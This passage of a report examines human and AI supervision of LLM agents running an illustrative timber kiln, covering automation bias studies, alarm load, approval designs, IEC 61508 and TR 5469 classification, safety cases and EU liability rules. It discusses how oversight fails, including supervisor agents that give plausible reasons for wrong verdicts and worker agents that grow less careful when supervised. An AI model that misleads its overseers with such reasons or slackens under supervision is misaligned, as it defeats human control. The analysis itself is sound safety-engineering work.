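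*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a task closer to reviewing an agent's proposals. Thirty-six people supervised a coding agent through six short programming jobs. In two jobs, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator's confidence is poor evidence that the review was good.

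When the checks failed visibly, participants readily found the fault. They also stayed alert briefly afterwards, fixing 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next job but only 1 of 11 when a correct job came in between. That comparison rests on few cases, but both results fit the pattern in the alarm drills that people respond well to a clear signal and poorly to work that looks finished.

Repeated approval makes this worse. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Hyrax reports a more direct test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 (13.6%) of 1,053 dangerous commands and an AI reviewer caught 937. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the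 AI reviewer, the commands were for software, and the comparison leaves out false alarms. Still, the test suggests that a person clicking through requests can be a much weaker check than the supervisor agent.

People don't always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. A kiln operator who distrusts the agents could turn down sensible changes all week, which would delay the drying of the boards.

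### From one kiln to fifty

The main guidance on how many alarms one person can handle comes from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their limits for steady running. The target is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. An operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process respond. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, which is more than one operator can manage.

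The target of one every ten minutes allows 144 a day. The kiln's supervisor agent wrongly blocks about one proposal a day, which is a trivial load. With 50 kilns and one person on shift, there would be about 50 false blocks a day, or one every half-hour. That is about a third of the target, but the operator also has ordinary alarms to answer. If the supervisor agent also escalated 2% of proposals because it was unsure, the total would rise to 150 a day, slightly over the target before counting those alarms.

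The operator would also learn that the blocks are nearly always wrong, with only one correct block about every two days, and could start to ignore them. According to HPOG, a group that works on human performance in oil and gas, operators at an Australian gas plant received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them before explosions there killed two people in 1998.

Alarms can also come in bursts that an average doesn't show. If the shared boiler loses pressure, all 50 worker agents may propose changes within minutes. If the supervisor agent blocks them all, the operator gets 50 alarms, five times the flood threshold. Software can group the 50 blocks into one message about the boiler. Ranking alarms by urgency also helps. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested ranking on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly students. Those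 with ranked alarms made fewer errors in the scenario with an alarm flood, but not in the two quieter ones.

### Three forms of approval

The owner can ask a person to approve every action, approve only the exceptions, or review decisions afterwards.

| Form | Requests a day, 1 kiln | Requests a day, 50 kilns | Can the operator catch the supervisor agent's misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 100 | 5,000, or one every 17 seconds | Yes, before any harm |
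| Approve exceptions | 1 | 50 | No, because they never reach the operator |
| Review the riskiest 2% afterwards | 2 | 100, at a convenient time | Only those in the 2%, and only if the harm is slow |

An operator who approves every action at one kiln has to find one dangerous proposal among about 100,000 that the supervisor agent has passed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. At that pace, reviewing 100 proposals a day would take 18 hours. An operator who clicked through them and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's test, would reduce accidents at the kiln from one in 274 years to one in about 317.

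The usual way to save a person's attention is to send them only exceptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires after 25 requests. When the software escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated about two-thirds. The simulation shows that more escalation can make a system less safe, but the percentages themselves are not useful because Turan assumed the rate of tiring instead of measuring it in people.

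This form has a serious weakness at the kiln, because an operator who can approve exceptions can also release a change that the supervisor agent was right to block. The supervisor agent stops 3.285 unsafe proposals a year. If the operator wrongly released one in ten of them, another 0.33 a year would get through, and the kiln would have one accident in 144 years. An operator who caught only 13.6% would release nearly three a year. Together with those the supervisor agent misses, about 3.2 unsafe changes a year would reach the trip, compared with 3.65 without the supervisor agent. The operator would probably do better than that, because a warning with a reason should get more attention than a routine request. It would be safer to let the operator always turn the heat down alone, but require a second person to release a blocked increase. According to ETN, many critical sites already require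 a second specialist to check changes that a person makes to the network.

Reviewing decisions afterwards puts no time pressure on anyone. It comes too late to stop a fire that starts within the hour, but it can catch a drying schedule that would crack thick oak over three days.

### Where human approval earns its place

Timber dries slowly, which makes human approval more practical. Bridges and colleagues cite older estimates that a nuclear control-room operator has a 90% chance of making a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40. Many decisions at a kiln can wait 40 minutes. In that time, the operator can ask the forklift driver what is in the stack, which neither agent can find out if the load's label is wrong. An operator can also recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

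Approval works best for a few large decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve nearly all single requests. Plans may need changes more often than single requests do, but users evidently read them. If each kiln load takes ten days, 50 kilns start five loads a day. An operator could spend 20 minutes on each load's drying plan and finish in under two hours. Software would then hold the agents to the approved plans.

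An operator need only review easily reversible changes within the plan, such as slightly more heat for an hour, after they are made. If a change could permanently damage the load, the operator should approve it first, provided the process can wait. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that a company shouldn't build the process if it can neither provide one nor accept the consequences.

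### What the screen must show

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises current agent software for presenting its processing in its own terms and neglecting what the person needs. A kiln operator needs four things on one screen.

The operator should see raw readings straight from the sensors, along with the recent trend, and should see the reading from the trip's own thermometer next to the one from the thermometer the agents use. Bainbridge mentions a suggestion to wire the main displays directly to the plant so that they still work when the computer fails.

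**The proposal** should give the present setting, the new one, the expected effect and the way to undo it.

**The reasons** should come last. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator can easily check "Vent 3 is 80% open" if the measured position is beside it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. However, all of Chanda and colleagues' physicians decided first, and many still gave up correct answers.

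**The time left** is a sum that ordinary software can do:

time left = (trip temperature − present temperature) ÷ fastest rise − time the coils keep heating

At 76 °C, this gives (90 − 76) ÷ 1 − 5 = 9 minutes. The screen should also show what will happen if nobody answers. An unanswered proposal to add heat should always count as refused.

Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the kiln's operator can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse, the operator will approve some proposals that should be refused.

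## What can be certified and how a safety case is built

A supplier may truthfully tell a plant owner that a supervisor agent is certified, even if the certificate has nothing to do with the agent's verdicts. People use "certified" to mean four different things.

| Subject of the certificate | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as a thermometer or a safety controller | The design and failure data meet a standard | Whether the rest of the protection works |
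| A safety function, such as the kiln's trip | The whole chain from sensor to heating valve reaches its SIL in this plant | Whether the agents call on the trip more often than the owner assumed |
| A company's management system, under ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has policies, named roles, risk assessments and audits for its AI | Whether any particular AI product works |
| A plant, through a regulator's approval | The regulator accepted the plant as the owner described it | Later changes, and details that the regulator did not examine |

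The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 but certifies nothing itself. Independent companies such as the TÜV testing firms assess components against the standard, which is sometimes called safety certification, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). A component's certificate doesn't extend to the whole safety function. Under the 2025 draft of the standard's third edition, developers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that part doesn't get a final SIL. Suppose the trip consists of a thermometer, a controller and a valve, each with a PFD of 0.004. (All the kiln's numbers are illustrative.) Each part is in the SIL 2 range, but their combined PFD is about 0.012, which is only SIL 1.

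The standard AI suppliers are most likely to mention is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how a company manages its AI. Certification is a good sign because an auditor has checked that the supplier assesses risks and assigns responsibilities, but the auditor didn't measure how often the supervisor agent approves a dangerous heat setting. Regulatory approval matters most in sectors such as offshore oil and nuclear power, and a timber kiln would not normally need it.

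### How IEC 61508 deals with software

Hardware wears out, so engineers can count failures and estimate a rate. A programming mistake, by contrast, is there from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove it.

According to the 2025 draft, the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, so the standard instead prescribes ways of specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, which become stricter as the SIL rises. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim that the safety function achieves its target failure rate. An independent assessor checks that the requirements have been met. For example, under a checklist from the 61508 Association (2023), the assessor looks for a development plan that names the people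 responsible, the verification activities and the procedure for modifications, and for controls that keep every version and change on record.

This works well for the kiln's fixed limits. The owner specifies that the heat setting may not exceed 60% while the vents are closed, a programmer writes a few lines of code to enforce the limit, and the assessor can read those lines and see which tests cover them. A language model has no such lines to read because its behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, and nobody can point to the part that determines its estimate of how much heat oak tolerates.

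The owner has a measured miss rate for the supervisor agent, but the usual route for software in IEC 61508 relies on evidence about the development process. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but its use for safety-related software is controversial. Ladkin was writing about other neural networks, but the difficulty seems at least as great for language models. Measured rates may still gain acceptance. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the rate of unsafe actions, and tests of whether people can interrupt an agent, as evidence for functional-safety analysis.

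### AI in the 2010 edition

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has one row on AI in its table of techniques for software architecture (Part 3, Table A.2), titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation about the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use it at those levels after justifying it to the assessor.

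Papers disagree about how much the row covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advice against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, on the grounds that AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test against its specification. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reads it as a warning only about systems that correct their own faults or rearrange themselves while running. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) also links the row to fault correction, but concludes that software which learns from data cannot directly meet the standard's other requirements.

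The narrower reading fits the row's title better. The explanatory clause behind the row, quoted in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, is even favourable to AI. It suggests that AI could efficiently support "supervisory actions", which sounds a lot like the work of a supervisor agent. But the reason given is that developers might derive the AI's rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That describes earlier, rule-based AI, and a language model doesn't work that way.

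The dispute makes little difference to the kiln's owner, because the requirements for a specification and a reviewable design apply to a supervisor agent even if the row doesn't. Two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute, writing in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, found no usable information in the standard on dealing with AI.

### The third edition

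The third edition will be the first to sort AI into classes. The 2025 draft of Part 1, on BSI's site, covers software of "technology class I", and class II in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not class III. A note adds only that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. An assessor could therefore certify that a computer carries out a class III model's calculations correctly, but the model's judgements could still be bad.

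The draft of Part 3, which covers software, was inconsistent with this. Its scope, also on BSI's site, lists class III along with the other two and refers readers to the same outside documents.

Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but the standard was still unpublished in early December. The online standards catalogue Genorma has abstracts of the final drafts. The Part 1 abstract still mentions a clarification on AI, and the Part 4 abstract still lists definitions of the three classes. Neither gives the class III rule or shows whether the mismatch between Parts 1 and 3 remains. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. An owner who wants to rely on the class III wording should check the scope clause then.

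TS 22440 is further behind. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN, the German standards body, lists the requirements as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, and the guidance part appears in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The examples were a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, researchers still described TS 22440 as under development. The third edition may therefore come out before TS 22440, which its class II route depends on.

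### Three classes and six usage levels

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It defines them by how well existing methods work:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
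- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards don't work, and nobody knows additional methods that would be enough.

One product can contain components of several classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while deep-learning models are, according to the report, more likely to be class II or III.

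The usage level depends on what the AI does. The examples from the kiln are an interpretation of the report's definitions.

| Level | Use of the AI | Possible example at the kiln |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to trip the heat |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the trip's thermometer |
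| B1 | Helps only to develop a safety-related system, whose function may then decide automatically | A model helps write the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model drafts test cases for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A model writes the shift report |

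At level D, existing methods are enough for any class. At every other level, they are enough only for class I. Class II must meet additional requirements, and no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for class III.

The KAN article, written about a draft of TR 5469, criticizes this scheme on two grounds. First, the class depends on whether the technology complies with functional-safety standards and not on the technology's own features, although the report exists because those standards don't deal with AI. Second, the levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so a supervisor agent in a small kiln gets the same level as one in a refinery. Both criticisms seem fair. In practice, the class reflects the methods available at the time, so a model could move from class III to class II without changing.

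TR 5469 contains guidance and no requirements, but Ladkin notes that courts can take such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

### Where a supervisor agent falls

A supervisor agent's class has to be inferred from these definitions, and there is a reasonable case for class II. The kiln's agent has a narrow job, only three possible verdicts and a fixed version, and a simulator can test it on thousands of proposals. The owner could also write requirements for it, such as never approving a setting that would heat the air above 90 °C.

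But if the owner can state a requirement that precisely, ordinary software can usually enforce it, as the fixed limits already do. The supervisor agent handles situations that nobody wrote a rule for, so there is no specification to check its verdicts against. Ladkin calls a model traceable if it can output a chain of reasoning that shows its answers to be correct or justified. The reasons a supervisor agent gives with its verdicts don't meet this standard, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. Class III is therefore the safer assumption until TS 22440 or something like it offers an accepted method.

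The usage level in TR 5469 depends on how much the owner relies on the agent. If the kiln meets its accident target only because the supervisor agent stops nine in ten unsafe proposals, the agent is close to level A1. Level C includes AI that further reduces risk, but only if the risk stays acceptable when the AI fails. IEC 61511 may still let the owner credit the agent with a tenfold risk reduction as part of ordinary control, but the owner would have trouble reconciling that credit with TR 5469.

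Level D is the attractive one. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) claim it for a system that helps operators when a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, one AI model estimates the leak rate and a second predicts where the gas will spread and how uncertain the prediction is, so operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, which runs on conventional logic, closes the valves if the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast.

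They argue that the AI is outside the safety function and cannot interfere with it. But TR 5469's examples of level C include AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, and the forecast is meant to let operators avoid emergency shutdowns. The AI and the shutdown system can also use the same sensors. That doesn't let the AI disable the shutdown, but a faulty sensor could mislead the operators through the forecast and give the shutdown system a wrong reading at the same time.

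The kiln's supervisor agent fits the level C example even better, because each correct block removes a possible demand on the trip without anyone else acting. A class III model at level C has no accepted route. To argue for level D, the owner would have to show that the other protections keep the kiln safe however often the agents are wrong. That is the most important evidence to have, even though an assessor might still insist on level C.

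### What an assessor can examine today

The trip is the easiest part to certify because assessors have examined similar devices for decades. With a PFD of 0.01, it needs to meet SIL 1, and the assessor can check the thermometer, controller, valve, test interval and maintenance records.

The fixed limits, the backup controller and the gateway are also ordinary software and hardware. The owner claims at most a tenfold risk reduction for the limits or the backup, so neither needs a SIL, but an independent engineer can review every rule. An assessor can also check the software around the model and confirm that a "block" verdict leaves the heat unchanged, that a late approval expires and that the log records the model's version.

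An assessor can in principle evaluate the hardware that runs the model. But if the owner rents the model, that hardware is in a data centre that the owner's assessor probably can't inspect.

An assessor can check that the owner tested the agent's judgement honestly, with enough cases and correct labels, but no functional-safety standard currently provides a way to derive a SIL for a language model from good test results. A supplier who offers a "SIL 2 supervisor agent" should therefore have to explain which part the SIL refers to.

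### From checklists to an argument

Prescribed techniques fit AI badly, so *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes assurance cases instead, usually called safety cases when the subject is safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers choose measures for their own system and argue that these are sufficient, instead of looking up which techniques a SIL requires. Experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies discussed the proposal at a workshop, which revealed more about their opinions than about how well the method works.

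The draft third edition of IEC 61508 mentions a safety case as a way to demonstrate that a system meets the standard's requirements, so using one does not exempt the system from them. A safety case can also cover things for which the standard has no technique.

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), published by University of York researchers in 2021, sets out a method with six stages: defining the model's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The method suits a company that trains its own small model. A kiln owner who rents a language model knows little about its data or training, so those parts of the argument would be missing.

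UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 written mainly for self-driving vehicles, is more useful here because it covers the whole product. It requires a safety case and calls for the company to monitor indicators that would show if a claim in the case has become false.

### A safety case for the kiln

The kiln's owner can get around the gap in the evidence about the model by making a top claim that doesn't depend on the supervisor agent's judgement:

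*Even if the supervisor agent approves everything, the agents' proposals will cause no more than one fire in 1,000 years in this kiln.*

The earlier figures for unsafe proposals, the fixed limits, the backup controller and the trip give:

3.65 × 0.27 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00099 fires a year

That meets the target with no margin. Testing the trip every 100 days instead of every year lowers its PFD to 0.0027 and the fire rate to 0.00027 a year, or one fire in about 3,750 years. The case below assumes this schedule. It also assumes that the worker agent can cut the heat without approval, since the supervisor agent could otherwise cause fires by refusing.

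| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the owner knows how the agents could overheat a load, and how often they would | HAZOP and STPA records, and the worker agent's proposals in the simulator | Unsafe proposals may be far more common than 1 in 10,000 |
| **Independence:** no single fault defeats both the backup controller and the trip | Separate thermometers and wiring, and tests with injected faults | No practical test can find very rare shared faults |
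| **Measured error:** the limits stop 73% of unsafe proposals, and the supervisor agent adds no danger | Simulator runs with the limits alone, and with the supervisor agent added | The same engineers wrote the limits and the test cases |
| **Operation:** the trip and backup controller stay in service | Test records, a log of bypasses, and drills | Someone may forget to end a bypass |
| **Change:** the case still holds after each update | Fixed versions, repeated tests, and a count of the backup controller's activations | Something may change without the owner knowing |

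If unsafe proposals were ten times as common as the owner thinks, about ten a year would get past the fixed limits, which would put the backup controller in high-demand mode. With one test a year, the controller's own failure rate would be 0.2 a year. The kiln would then have 0.2 × 0.0027 = 0.00054 fires a year, or one in about 1,850 years, which still meets the target.

But this is only true if the backup controller fails because something in it has broken, and somebody repairs it after the trip acts. If it fails because its switching rule reacts too late for one load in ten, every extra demand adds risk, and the result is one fire in about 375 years. The owner needs to know why the backup controller fails, as well as how often. Running it in the simulator on the fastest-warming loads would help to show why.

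**Independence.** About one unsafe proposal a year gets past the fixed limits. If a fault that disables both the backup controller and the trip were present for one in 1,000 of these, that fault alone would use up the whole target. Ruling it out by testing would take about 3,000 realistic cases without a failure, and nobody knows how to draw a realistic sample of faults this rare. The sub-claim has to rest mainly on physical reasons, such as different types of thermometer in different places, and is the weakest part of the case.

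**Measured error.** Engineers who didn't think of a danger when they wrote the limits probably won't think of it when they write the tests, so the 73% may be too high. The safety case doesn't depend on that figure. Even if the limits stopped nothing, 3.65 unsafe proposals a year would reach the backup controller, and the high-demand calculation would again give one fire in about 1,850 years, under the same condition about why the backup controller fails. The supervisor agent could still add danger by making the worker agent less careful, as happened in some of the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. Running the worker agent with and without a mention of the supervisor agent would test for this.

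**Operation.** A technician who forgets to end a maintenance bypass, leaving the trip disabled for one day in every 100, adds 0.01 to its PFD. That is nearly four times the trip's PFD without the bypass. The kiln then has a fire about once every 800 years and misses its target. A timer that ends every bypass automatically would probably improve safety here more than a better language model would.

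**Change.** The supplier might alter the model, or the sawmill might start sending wetter wood. The owner can't detect every change directly, but the backup controller's activations are a good indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires. Even if the supervisor agent approves every proposal, the backup controller should activate only about once a year. If it activates four times in a year, the owner should suspend the agents' authority and reopen the case, because that would happen by chance in only about one year in fifty.

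### What the supervisor agent is then for

If the top claim holds without the supervisor agent, the owner might ask why the kiln needs one. If the agent misses 37% of the unsafe proposals that get past the limits, it would reduce fires from one in 3,750 years to about one in 10,000 years, but Bridges and colleagues consider calculated risks that low to be meaningless.

The agent is more useful for protecting the timber, since the trip doesn't prevent cracked boards. The owner can write a second, less strict case for product losses and base it on the agent's measured miss rate. If bad schedules would otherwise spoil ten loads a year and the agent catches seven, it may well pay for itself, and the owner doesn't need a SIL to show that. In a semi-critical setting, it seems most sensible to protect people with equipment that an assessor can examine and to use the agent to protect the product,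 where the owner can tolerate its mistakes and learn from them.

### When a safety case only confirms

A well-known weakness of safety cases is that their writers may assume the system is safe and miss evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the accident, and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this is a general risk, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

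Supporters of safety cases can answer that checklists can lead to the same complacency, since a team can complete every step without thinking about the hazard. A written argument at least lets an outsider see which claim depends on which evidence, but this helps only if an outsider reads it and has a reason to object.

The kiln's owner could hire an engineer who had no part in the design, provide the simulator and all the documents, and pay the engineer for each way they find to start a fire that the case doesn't mention. If a competent engineer with enough time finds nothing, that is useful evidence, though it can't rule out a danger that the simulator leaves out. The doubts should stay in the document with a record of what the owner did about each one. Some, like the possibility of a rare fault shared by the backup controller and the trip, will remain open for as long as the kiln runs,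 and the person who approves the case should sign next to those too.

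## Who answers for the supervisor's judgements

The person who approves the safety case takes responsibility for its unresolved doubts, but that approval does little to settle who answers for an accident that injures someone. Several companies and people will have shaped the decision that went wrong, and a court, a safety inspector and the victim's colleagues may each hold a different party responsible.

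### An accident at the kiln

The following accident is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. An integrator, a company that builds systems from other firms' parts, delivers the kiln's two agents in March 2027. The supervisor agent and the trip are the only protections. One night in November, a vent jams shut while its sensor still reports it open. The worker agent proposes more heat, and the supervisor agent approves. The trip should act at 90 °C, but a technician bypassed it for maintenance that afternoon and forgot to restore it. An alarm at 76 °C gives the control-room operator nine minutes to cut the heat. The operator, who has 50 kilns and a boiler fault to deal with, notices the alarm after twelve minutes and sends a colleague to look. The load catches fire as the colleague opens the door, and he suffers serious burns.

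| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and published limitations | Its models sometimes trust a wrong reading; it had never heard of this kiln | Warn customers more clearly |
| Integrator | What the supervisor agent reads and checks | The agent had missed 4 of 30 jammed vents in the simulator | Compare the vent sensor with the outgoing air |
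| Plant owner | Staffing, maintenance and the decision to let the agents act | Technicians had left the trip bypassed twice that year | Fit a timer that ends bypasses, or add the backup controller |
| Safety assessor | Whether the trip passed its assessment | The trip had no such timer | Make the timer a condition instead of a recommendation |
| Control-room operator | The heat, for nine minutes | What the alarm showed | Cut the heat before sending anyone |

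The model provider had the most influence over how the supervisor agent judges proposals, but it could do little about this fire. The plant owner had the most chances to prevent it, months before it happened. The technician made the most obvious mistake, but the plant was already badly set up, because one forgotten switch could remove the last protection.

### Accountability, liability and blame

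A person who is accountable for a decision has to explain it and put right what went wrong. Legal liability means a court can order someone to pay compensation, or can punish them. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could reasonably have done.

Liability and blame can fall on different people. The integrator may be liable even if nobody there was careless, because some product laws don't require fault. The technician was careless but will probably pay nothing, since employers are usually liable for mistakes staff make at work. If a manager rejected the bypass timer to save money, she may deserve more blame than either, even though she was asleep when the fire started.

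The supervisor agent cannot bear any of the legal duties. It isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it owns nothing it could pay with. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

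The law treats companies as persons, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots. The EU has not adopted the idea. A company has assets, and directors whom a court can hold responsible. An agent with legal personality but no assets would mainly protect the firms behind it from liability.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

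The EU's AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it at work. At the kiln, the integrator is the provider and the plant owner is the deployer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under guidelines the Commission published in November 2026, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, with or without technical control. The owner is therefore still the deployer if it leaves the technical settings to others.

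*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds the companies that supply the underlying model and those that retrain it for a special purpose. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. For example, the kiln's integrator might rent the model through a cloud company and run it in a third firm's agent software.

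The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and pressure equipment

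The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, shows that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026.

Neither date comes before the kiln fire. A system already in service on the relevant date also stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Replacing the supervisor agent's model might be such a change.

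AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). A component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

The kiln's supervisor agent probably meets the first test, because its job includes blocking settings that could start a fire. The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its manuals and sales material, so a provider that advertises protection against fires can't claim the agent is only a convenience.

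If the agent's only job were to prevent cracked boards, whether it counted as a safety component would depend on what its failure could cause. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although saving gas isn't a safety function, the AI is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. The draft, which isn't binding, also requires the danger to be more than theoretical, so an owner whose fixed limits, backup controller and trip keep the kiln safe whatever the agents do could argue that a failure of the agent endangers nobody. The owner in this accident could not argue this, because the kiln had no backup controller and technicians kept leaving the trip bypassed.

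Even then, most of the Act would not apply to the kiln directly. A kiln with powered fans is probably machinery, and the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The trade union federation industriAll Europe calls the move one of the most alarming parts of the agreement and objects to the narrower definition of a safety component. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the gap before the new requirements arrive. Machines must still meet the general safety requirements in the meantime, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes, so the gap concerns only AI-specific rules.

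A second gap may last longer. The new machinery requirements must reflect the Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Omnibus omits from that list Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Unless the Commission goes further than it has to, the kiln's owner may never come under those duties.

The Act still fully covers pressure equipment, such as the sawmill's steam boiler. If a supervisor agent were a safety component of a boiler that needs an outside assessment, the full set of duties would apply from August 2028. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints the current text, which requires the provider to run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, get the system through its conformity assessment and correct faults found later.

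The deployer's duties are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The sawmill would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- suspend use if the system may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
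- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace

The provider must also make oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone probably won't prevent it.

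### Machinery law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it covers the agents that the integrator delivers in March. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, and a plant owner can become one without intending to. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to repeat the process behind the machine's CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU law. A change is substantial if the original maker didn't plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the risk is serious enough to require new protection that alters the existing safety circuit.

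Adding agents that can overheat the kiln could meet all three conditions, since the earlier calculations showed that the original trip was not good enough once the agents were in charge. Leaving the trip unchanged wouldn't help the owner, because the test is whether the risk requires new protection. Before installation, the owner and the integrator should agree in writing which of them is the manufacturer of the modified kiln.

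It is less clear whether the supervisor agent needs an outside assessment. The Regulation requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An integrator could argue that a model with a fixed version doesn't evolve. A regulator could answer that training has already produced behaviour nobody specified, and that this is why an outsider should assess it. The answer also determines whether the agent meets the second condition for being classed as high-risk AI.

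### Compensation under the new product liability rules

The laws above set out what companies must do before and after they supply a system, while the revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. The revised directive explicitly counts software as a product, including software that a customer rents over the internet.

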